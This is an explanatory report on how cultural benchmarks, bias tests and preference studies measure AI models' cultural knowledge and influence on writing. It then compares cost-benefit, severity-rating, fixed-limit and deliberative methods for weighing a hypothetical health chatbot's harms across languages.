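The models can hardly read Ekpeye. They read Lingala well but do much worse on questions about the lives of the people who speak it, and better translation alone would not help with that. With only 100 local questions, the corrected local scores have a margin of error of almost 20 points, and the local questions for some languages are harder than those for others. The gap for Lingala is still too large to be chance.

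Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, report a similar pattern for a much larger Nigerian language. They built their test from Igbo cultural sources and had native speakers verify it. Most models lacked the cultural knowledge even when they answered in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse. Uzor and colleagues conclude that models can answer multiple-choice questions by pattern-matching without understanding the culture, and recommend human judges as the standard.

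Models do worse on cultural tests that use pictures than on those that use text. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about the world's cuisines, the best model scored 57%, while guessing would score 25%. Its wrong answers came from the same cultural family as the correct cuisine no more often than chance would predict. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 models on social norms in images and found that most did worse on non-Western countries and the Global South, although Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the exceptions.

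### Judging manners

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can apply a norm to a situation. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to classify this as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The answer key for Egypt is "unacceptable", because guests should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty. Along with the story, the easiest version of the test includes this rule, and the hardest includes only the name of a country.

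Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. Given the rule, GPT-5.6 judged 89.5% of the stories correctly and Gemini 3.8 judged 92.8%. Given only the country, they scored 55.9% and 65.3%. The models seem to have little information about manners abroad.

Singh and colleagues show that this reading is wrong. For 797 of the 2,615 stories, the correct answer is "neither", because the story's rule comes from another culture and has nothing to do with what happens. A model that isn't given the rule has no basis for choosing that answer. Gemini got none of the 797 right in the country-only version, so all its correct answers came from the other 1,818 stories, and it must have judged about 94% of those correctly. When GPT-5.6 had to choose between acceptable and unacceptable, it was right about 78% of the time. The two models therefore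 differ considerably, but the headline scores greatly understate both models' knowledge of etiquette.

The answer key also has a weakness, because Rao and colleagues took the norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organizations created to teach Australians about other cultures. The Atlas relies on interviews with members of each community, but GPT-4 turned its norms into stories, and crowdworkers from only three countries (the United States, Mexico and India) checked a sample of the stories covering all 75 countries. A model that scores 94% roughly matches what a good guidebook tells visitors. Some people in those countries might disagree with the guidebook, such as Egyptians who finish their plates.

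### Swapping names and foods

A model can also reveal a cultural lean when nobody asks it about culture. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 sentences in Arabic from social media and removed a name, food, drink or place from each. In one, the writer boasts of Arab cooking skills and says what they made today. Naous and colleagues then compared how probable a model considered Arab and Western ways to fill the gap:

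bias score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable ÷ all pairs

Fifty Arab dishes and 50 Western ones make 2,500 Arab-Western pairs. If the model assigns the Western dish a higher probability in 1,250 of them, it scores 50%. A well-adapted model should score close to 0% in sentences that clearly call for something Arab. The 16 models in the study mostly scored between 40% and 60%, and even those trained only on Arabic text did poorly.

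Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items. A model with no preference would also score 50%, so the result is better evidence that the models ignored the context. That is still a failure, because a person reading the sentence about Arab cooking would consider an Arab dish more likely than lasagne.

Their other tests show unequal treatment more directly, and a value survey would not have detected it. When they changed only the name of a story's main character, models more often described Arab characters as poor and Western ones as wealthy. Many stories about Arabs began with a birth into "a poor and modest family". Most models were also worse at recognizing Arab place names, and nearly all were more likely to mistake a positive sentence for a negative one if it mentioned something Arab.

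The training data may be part of the cause. Of six collections of Arabic text, Arabic Wikipedia leaned furthest towards Western items, because many of its articles are about Western subjects. Local news and social media posts leaned least. The models in the study are now old, but anyone can repeat the story test on a current chatbot. The health ministry could do so by changing the patient's name in a question about chest pain and checking whether the advice differs.

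### Asking people which answers they prefer

A benchmark with an answer key requires someone to decide in advance which answers are correct. Another approach is to show people a model's answers and ask which they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. They rated models' answers in conversations, many about controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom. The dataset doesn't include the preferences of people who don't speak English.

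*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people conducted for Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language, each with four possible answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a model's default. For example, someone struggling with a loss might prefer an answer that draws on faith or one that says healing takes time.

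People in every country disagreed widely. Most chose a mixture of answers, and large groups leaned towards each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. In English, all 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested answered almost entirely on the secular, self-expression side. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards the other side.

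Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people made choices that, on average, fell in the same region of values as the models'. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, and the main analysis excluded cases where people chose the default answer.

The study also shows that asking people which answer they prefer cannot reveal a preference that none of the answers expresses. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the instructions asked for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used the second method to collect 233,319 comparisons for a public dataset, Community Alignment. They also found that standard training methods could not teach a model traditional preferences from PRISM's answers,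 because too few of those answers expressed traditional values.

In other exercises, people look for failures. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries, many of them experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to provoke four models into giving biased answers about the participants' own societies. A larger group took part online. More than two thirds of the successful attempts were in regional languages, but how worrying that is depends on what share of all attempts were in those languages. Exercises like this are good at uncovering stereotypes that outsiders would not think to test for, but they can't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

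National samples can hide differences between regions. For the dataset *DOSA* (2024), Seth and colleagues had 260 people from 19 regions of India play a game in which they named and described objects from local life. Language models' ability to identify the objects from the descriptions varied considerably between regions.

### Who speaks for a community

Many cultural tests rely on five people per country. If 10% of a population has a custom of its own, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five randomly chosen people will follow it. Myung and colleagues found so few annotators for North Korea that they had to relax the rule about having lived there, and a South Korean researcher checked the data.

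Quality control can remove disagreement too. CulturalBench keeps a question only if at least four of its five annotators choose the same answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. A question about a custom that 70% of people follow would pass this filter only about half the time. The remaining questions have clearer answers, but they test customs on which people agree, and a chatbot is more likely to cause offence over customs on which they disagree. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends that tests distinguish real violations of a norm from reasonable local variation.

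What a project offers contributors affects who takes part. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a comparison of questions in English and local languages, paid native speakers $15 an hour. *Global PIQA* made every contributor a co-author instead of paying them, which gave people a reason to write good questions but appealed mainly to researchers. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that its examples are snapshots and do not represent entire cultures. Crowdwork websites have few members in many places, so Myung and colleagues had to find annotators themselves for 8 of their 16 countries and regions.

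People who use AI in English also have too much influence on general tests. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76% of the prompts were in English, although English speakers make up about 26% of internet users. A developer who tunes a model to win these comparisons is therefore tuning it mostly for people who write in English.

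Translating an existing test is cheaper than writing a new one, but some questions don't translate well. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has words for only three colours, so the translator for *Global PIQA* had to borrow words for blue and yellow. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. A question about melting and dissolving sugar failed in at least 25 languages because they use the same verb for both. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, found that tests involving native speakers differed clearly from uncorrected machine translations. It also warns that text from a language model can have the same faults as machine translation.

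### Who controls the questions

A good cultural test contains knowledge that a community may not want to give away. A description of a ceremony or a healing practice could help researchers find a model's mistakes, but it could also become free training data. One contributor's consent may not be enough when the knowledge belongs to a group.

Indigenous peoples have developed principles for this situation. First Nations in Canada use OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under both, the community has a say in who uses the data and for what, even after collection. This is stricter than ordinary research consent, which usually covers only the individual participant and ends when the study does.

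Open publication makes such control difficult. *Global PIQA* forbids training AI on its questions, but developers could still do so by accident or in secret. The suspiciously high scores on the old BLEnD questions illustrate the risk. *Global PIQA* also warns that covering more languages is not always better, and that researchers should ask communities whether and how they want to be included.

A community could instead keep its questions private, run the test itself and publish only the scores. Outsiders would then have to trust its marking, and the questions would still pass through the model company's computers each time the community tested a model. The ministry could reduce the second problem by requiring the company in its contract not to keep the questions.

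### An experiment on writing

None of these tests shows whether a system changes the people who use it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tried to measure this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had all lived only in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

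The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants accepted 12% of the suggestions they saw, but accepted text made up about half of what Indian participants wrote and 42% of what American participants wrote. Both groups finished faster with AI, but the Indian participants gained less from each suggestion they accepted and changed the suggestions more often.

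Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. They also trained a program to predict the writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the email, which contains no foods or festivals as clues to the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

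AI suggestions moved Indians' writing toward that of Americans without AI more than they moved Americans' writing toward that of Indians without AI, though both effects were small. Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups. The content also changed. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with their families, while those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and happiness.

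The experiment is good evidence that suggestions change the text people produce, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. The statistical tests make the change in similarity look more certain than it is, since they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them. The evidence that people changed their choices is weak. Indian celebrities appeared in 54% of Indians' texts without AI (13 of 24 people) and 44% with it (16 of 36), a gap that chance could easily produce.

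Agarwal and colleagues also did not test what participants later wrote without help. If half of each text comes from the same model, the texts will become more similar even if the writers do not change. Americans' texts also became more like one another, so part of the effect comes from sharing an assistant, whatever its cultural leaning. Giving a third group suggestions based on Indian writing would have shown how much of the effect was due to the model's Western leaning.

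### Whether language is converging outside experiments

Changes in published writing are easy to detect. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They used trends from before ChatGPT to predict how often each word would appear in 2024, then looked for words far more common than predicted, such as "delves". They estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. This figure measures the use of language models, not changes in how people write unaided.

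Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers more often used words that it uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some academics may have been reading from scripts edited by ChatGPT, but this is less likely in a casual podcast. People may also have picked up the words from one another or from articles, in which case AI influenced even speakers who never used it.

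The spread of a few fashionable words does not show that a culture is being lost. English speakers have picked up new words from newspapers, television and the internet without coming to agree about religion or family. No similar study has tracked a custom, such as a family deciding together about a parent's treatment, and customs leave no searchable record like a transcript.

Many communities were becoming more alike long before chatbots, because of television, schooling in a national language, migration to cities and social media. These causes mostly work gradually, so an effect of AI should appear as a break in the trend after people gain access. The effect should be larger among heavier users and in languages that models handle well, and it should move people towards habits peculiar to the models. A rise in the use of "delve" is useful evidence because no earlier fashion was pushing speakers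 towards the word. Many societies were already becoming more secular, so a rise in secular values would be much weaker evidence.

Interruptions in access can also help separate a system's effects from those of other media. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, while television and social media continued. That is long enough to see a change in people's writing but far too short to see a change in their values.

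Random assignment would separate the effects of AI from these older causes more convincingly. The ministry could randomly assign districts to receive a chatbot that suggests discussing serious decisions with relatives, a version without that suggestion, or no chatbot. After two years, it could ask people in all three groups, including those who never used the chatbot, who took part in their family's last major medical decision. Comparing the districts that had a chatbot with those that had none would show whether either version had changed the custom.

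### Small languages

AI could also help a small language survive by making it useful for more purposes. In November 2025, Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no AI system had transcribed before. Meta reports that the system gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages. Speakers of the ministry's four languages that have no telephone line could benefit greatly from such tools, especially those who cannot read.

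People will not necessarily speak a language more because a tool works in it. Languages die out mainly when parents stop using them with their children, which depends on work, schools and prestige as well as software. If the chatbot answers well in the national language and badly in a smaller one, it may give bilingual patients another reason to switch. The contest results for Irish suggest this worry is realistic. The winning system scored 59% when it answered questions about Ireland in English and 49% when it answered in Irish.

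Poor machine translation can do more lasting damage. Many contributors to the Greenlandic Wikipedia did not speak Greenlandic and filled the site with machine-translated articles full of errors. In 2025 its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked to close it. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so errors in a small edition can end up in the next model's output and then in new articles. Small languages may lack the amount of good text that dilutes such errors in large ones.

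The ministry could at least measure whether its own chatbot leads patients to use their own language more or less. It could record which language patients start in, how often they switch to the national language partway through, and whether they return to their own language next time. If speakers of one language switched much more often than others, the ministry could have native speakers check the answers in that language. A survey of language use at home, before the launch and some years later, would show whether the effect went beyond the chatbot.

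## Comparing harms of different kinds

Even if the health ministry could measure every effect of its chatbot, it would still have to weigh deaths, carbon emissions and damage to a custom against each other and against the benefits. It could convert everything into money, rate each harm by its severity, set limits that no benefit can override, or let the people affected deliberate.

A hypothetical example shows how the results can differ. The ministry can launch the chatbot in all six languages or leave out the sixth, which about 300,000 adults speak and the telephone line has never covered. These adults' families usually decide together about an elderly parent's treatment, but the chatbot tends to present such decisions as the patient's alone. All the numbers in the table are made up.

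| Effect each year | First five languages | Sixth language |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented because patients seek care sooner | 10 | 2 |
| Deaths caused by wrong reassurance | 3 | 1 |
| Share of emergencies the chatbot underestimates | 2% | 6% |

The chatbot costs $6 million a year to run in either case. Its electricity causes about 28 tonnes of emissions, as estimated earlier.

### Putting a price on everything

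Cost-benefit analysis expresses each effect in money, usually as the amount people would pay to gain or avoid it, and favours the option with the largest net benefit. It assumes that all effects fit on one scale and that one person's gain can offset another's loss.

Suppose the value of a statistical life in this country is $2 million, and a survey finds that speakers of the sixth language would each pay $5 a year, or $1.5 million in total, to protect their custom from the chatbot. The damage from the electricity, about $7,800, is too small to matter. The net benefits are:

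five languages = 7 × $2 million − $6 million = $8 million

six languages = 8 × $2 million − $6 million − $1.5 million = $8.5 million

The ministry should therefore launch in all six languages. But the survey could instead have asked how much money people would accept to let the custom weaken. Answers to that question are usually higher, partly because people's income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. If the average answer is $20, the harm to the custom is valued at $6 million, the net benefit of six languages falls to $4 million, and the ministry should launch in only five.

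Before the ministry can do the calculation, it has to decide whether the speakers are entitled to keep their custom undisturbed, because the right question depends on that.

In practice, the analysts who choose the questions have a lot of influence, as do people with more money to spend on what they want. Most defenders of the method want elected officials to make the final decision. They argue that the analysis makes trade-offs visible, so an official who rejects the result has to explain why.

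### Muller's comparison of AI's damage with its gains

Muller applies the money method to AI in the United States. AI accounts for $3.7 billion a year of the damage from data centres' electricity use. If AI raises GDP by 0.5%, or about $154 billion, the damage is 2.4% of the gain. It is about 1% of the gain if AI raises GDP by 1%, and 12% if AI raises it by 0.1%.

One objection is that Muller assumes the gain instead of measuring it. An economist can reply that its exact size hardly matters, because on these figures AI would only have to raise GDP by 0.012% to offset the damage. Even if AI caused all $24.6 billion of damage from American data centres, that would equal 16% of the gain from a 0.5% rise in GDP.

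This is a good reply for electricity, but the comparison leaves out water, chip manufacturing, and AI's effects on its users' health and culture, so it can't show that AI's benefits exceed its harms overall. GDP is also an imperfect measure of benefit because it includes, for example, the cost of treating illnesses caused by pollution.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is between AI with its pollution and no AI at all. Most real decisions are about damage that companies could avoid while keeping most of the benefits. At Southaven, pollution controls could prevent most of the estimated deaths without shutting down the data centre. Many economists would accept this point and recommend a tax equal to the damage, so that companies cut pollution wherever that costs less than the tax.

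A small national average can also hide much higher figures in some states. The damage from all data centres is 5% of the data processing industry's GDP nationally, but Muller finds that it is 5.5 times the industry's GDP in North Dakota and more than twice its GDP in Wyoming. Muller assigns the damage to the state where the data centre operates, wherever the harm occurs, so these figures don't measure the damage that people in those states suffer.

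The figures show that the industry's income and the damage arise in different places. California has 37% of the industry's GDP and causes 2% of the damage, while Virginia has less than 3% of the GDP and causes almost 18%. The rise in pollution around Southaven is better evidence that some people bear much more of the burden than others.

Economists can respond by calculating the harm separately for each place and giving more weight to losses among the poor. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to judging public projects, has suggested counting a pound about two and a half times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median. Applying that weight to all of AI's damage would raise the 2.4% figure to about 6%. Muller already makes one adjustment of this kind by valuing rich and poor people's lives equally.

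### Losers who receive nothing

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that benefit some people and harm others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In Muller's example, the winners could pay the losers $3.7 billion and keep about $150 billion, so AI's electricity use passes easily.

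One objection is that compensation does not help the people who are harmed if it is never paid. If we attribute 15% of Muller's total to AI, its share of the damage includes about 70 deaths a year from air pollution.

Defenders of the test reply that governments can help losers more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by rejecting worthwhile projects. They also argue that people who lose from one project will probably gain from others. Kaldor himself thought that whether to compensate losers was a political question, which economists had no special authority to answer.

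These replies are most convincing when winners and losers live in the same country and people who lose from one project gain from another. But about $3 billion of AI's damage comes from greenhouse gases, which mostly harm people abroad or in the future, and American taxes and benefits do not reach them. Someone who lives downwind of a coal plant may also lose from one data centre after another.

Paying people in advance for the risk from the air pollution would cost those who benefit only about $700 million a year, or two dollars per American, but nobody can compensate the people who die.

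### Why culture resists pricing

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them. For example, many people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Someone who thought the offer was fair would not have the kind of marriage these people value.

An economist might answer that people often take jobs that keep them away from home for months. Raz thinks accepting a job that is hard on a marriage differs from selling time with a spouse. Speakers of the sixth language might similarly refuse to put a price on deciding together as a family, yet accept some weakening of the custom in exchange for better medical advice. Analysts often exclude people who refuse to name a price, so the survey may leave out those who care most.

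Another economist's reply is that every decision implies a price. If the ministry leaves out the sixth language to protect the custom, it gives up one life a year on balance and so values the custom at no less than $2 million. This is true, but the ministry can't use that price to decide, because the price is only known from the decision.

Philosophers also disagree about whether some values can be compared at all. Ruth Chang writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", but writers use the term for several different ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes being unable to say how much better one option is from being unable to rank the options at all. Cost-benefit analysis requires knowing how much better one option is, so it fails in both cases.

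Raz's best-known example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But the higher salary doesn't seem to do that, so the careers were not equal. Similarly, if the ministry can't decide between saving one more life a year and preserving the custom, cutting patients' waiting time by a minute would probably not settle the choice.

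Some philosophers reply that one option is better, but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases.

Chang argued in 1997 that two things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, starting with the bad one and ending with Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks that one such small improvement could not make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

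The same reasoning applies to the custom. If the chatbot saved 10,000 lives a year, launching it would clearly be better than preserving the custom. Lowering that number by one life at a time should never make the two options incomparable, although critics dispute this step. Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* contrasts parity with the "standard view" that there are only three ways to rank things.

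The disagreement affects who should decide. If the problem is ignorance, more research might reveal the right answer. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that when two options are on a par, preferring either one is rational. Two communities could then make opposite choices without either being mistaken, which is a good reason to let the speakers of the sixth language choose for themselves.

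### Rating how severe each harm is

Severity ratings do not require a common unit. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, has assessors consider four things about each harm:

- scale, or how serious it is;
- scope, or how many people it affects and for how long;
- reversibility, or how far those people can return to their earlier situation;
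- probability.

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be remedied. A company that cannot deal with all its harms at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irreversible if it delayed.

This method differs from cost-benefit analysis in two ways. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of 100 deaths counts the same as one certain death. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations' guide to the principles, gives severity more weight than probability, so a company should not dismiss a disaster because it is unlikely. The guide also considers money only to the extent that it can restore people to their earlier situation, so a fatal mistake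 remains severe even if the company can afford to pay the family.

HUDERIA does not prescribe a way to combine the ratings. An early proposal for it used a formula:

risk = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

The proposal scores a harm by adding points for its gravity (1 to 4), its likelihood (1 to 4) and the number of people affected (from 0.5 for up to 10,000 people to 2 for over a million). It adds the scores because each step represents a harm several times as large, so adding steps is roughly like multiplying quantities. The number of people affected gets relatively little weight, since going from 10,000 to over a million adds only 1.5 points.

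If over a million people use the ministry's chatbot, deaths from wrong reassurance score the maximum of 10 (4 for gravity, 2 for numbers and 4 for likelihood). Four hundred deaths a year would score the same as four deaths. Lasting damage to the custom, which is possible but not certain, scores 7 (3 for gravity, 2 for numbers and 2 for likelihood).

The emissions are harder to score. The 28 tonnes of CO2e would score 4 as a minor and unlikely harm, but could score 10 as part of the harm that all emissions do to the biosphere. The Council of Europe encourages assessors to consider a system's effects on the environment and public health in combination with those of similar systems. This can reveal harms that add up, but the ministry should not treat the world's emissions as its own.

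The ministry can use the ratings to decide which harms to reduce first, but not whether to launch. Here the ratings imply that the ministry should start with false reassurance. Under HUDERIA, assessors then consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether existing methods would work better, and whether the effects are fair to different groups.

Under the United Nations principles, which are stricter about benefits, a company's good works do not make up for a failure to respect human rights. This clearly rules out excusing pollution by building a school, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that prevents 12 deaths and causes 4, because the same service produces both the benefit and the harm.

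Under HUDERIA, the authorities or the project team choose how to combine the ratings and how much to involve other people. The United Nations principles leave decisions to the company but expect it to consult the people it may harm. Supporters of both want those responsible to get help from human rights experts and affected groups in making these judgements. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) provides more detailed resources for identifying risks, the first stage, but users still have to make the judgements themselves.

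### Limits that no benefit can buy off

Some harms may be unacceptable whatever the benefits. HUDERIA lets assessors reject a system at an early stage if its use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. US air pollution law contains a different kind of limit, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards.

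The most extreme justification for a fixed limit is what the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping", in which even a small amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. This is implausible for the risk of death, because it would rule out ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians. A limit on how an institution may treat people is easier to defend. For example, the ministry could forbid the chatbot from hiding from an adult patient that the law lets her decide alone.

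Suppose the ministry also decides that the chatbot may not underestimate more than 3% of emergencies in any language. In the sixth language it underestimates 6%, so the ministry launches in only the other five. Leaving out the sixth language prevents one death from wrong reassurance, but two people die whom the chatbot would have saved.

A defender of the limit could say that the state should not knowingly give one group a worse service, and that the contractor would have little reason to improve a version already in use. A critic could answer that speakers of the sixth language have no telephone line and would be better off with the flawed chatbot. Even a fixed limit depends on the choice of baseline, since the sixth language might well pass if the limit instead required that no language group be worse off than before.

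Lawmakers and regulators usually set such limits, and courts enforce them. Defenders support this because they think a majority should not be able to trade away a minority's basic rights. But someone still has to choose a limit of, say, 3% rather than 2% or 5%, which is hard to do without considering costs and benefits.

### Deliberation by the people affected

In deliberation, people hear evidence, discuss it and reach a recommendation. In 2016 and 2017, for example, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion. It recommended changing the constitution, and about two thirds of voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum. The method assumes that people can change their minds for good reasons and participants can speak for those who are absent.

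The Council of Europe recommends involving people who face unusually high risks, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. It also suggests that assessors consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. The United Nations principles call for consulting people directly and overcoming language barriers. But both frameworks use consultation mainly to inform decision-makers, while supporters of deliberation want the people affected to have real influence over the result.

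Suppose a panel of 60 speakers of the sixth language meets doctors over several weekends. The panel might support a launch if the chatbot first offers to help arrange a family discussion, tells every adult she may decide alone, and passes possible emergencies to a nurse who speaks the language. Unlike the ministry's two original options, this plan could protect both the patients and the custom. A different panel might reject the chatbot altogether.

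The organizers' choices matter a great deal, and Okin's advice to consult women separately applies here too. Future generations cannot attend, and people downwind of a distant power station may not know that they are affected. Their absence matters little for 28 tonnes of emissions but would matter a lot if the ministry were planning a data centre with its own gas turbines.

### Where the verdicts part

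| Method | Verdict on the invented chatbot | Who has most influence | Who should decide, according to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Six languages if the survey asks what people would pay; five if it asks what they would accept | Analysts, and people able to pay | Elected officials, informed by the analysis |
| Severity ratings | Reduce wrong reassurance before launching | The project team or public authority | Those responsible, after consulting people at risk |
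| Fixed limits | Five languages until the sixth meets the 3% limit | Lawmakers, regulators and courts | Institutions that can protect minorities from a majority |
| Deliberation | Possibly six languages, with a changed chatbot | The panel and its organizers | The people affected |

The methods lead to different conclusions mainly about the sixth language. Under every method, the ministry has reason to reduce false reassurance and no good reason to reject the chatbot because of its electricity use.

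The ministry can combine the methods. It can use money to compare running costs and find the cheapest way to prevent a death. Fixed limits can stop the chatbot from withholding a patient's legal rights. Deliberation suits the custom best, because the speakers know most about its value and will have to live with any change.

If the ministry applies the 3% limit first, speakers of the sixth language never get to say whether they would prefer a chatbot that underestimates 6% of emergencies to no service. They should therefore take part in setting the limit.
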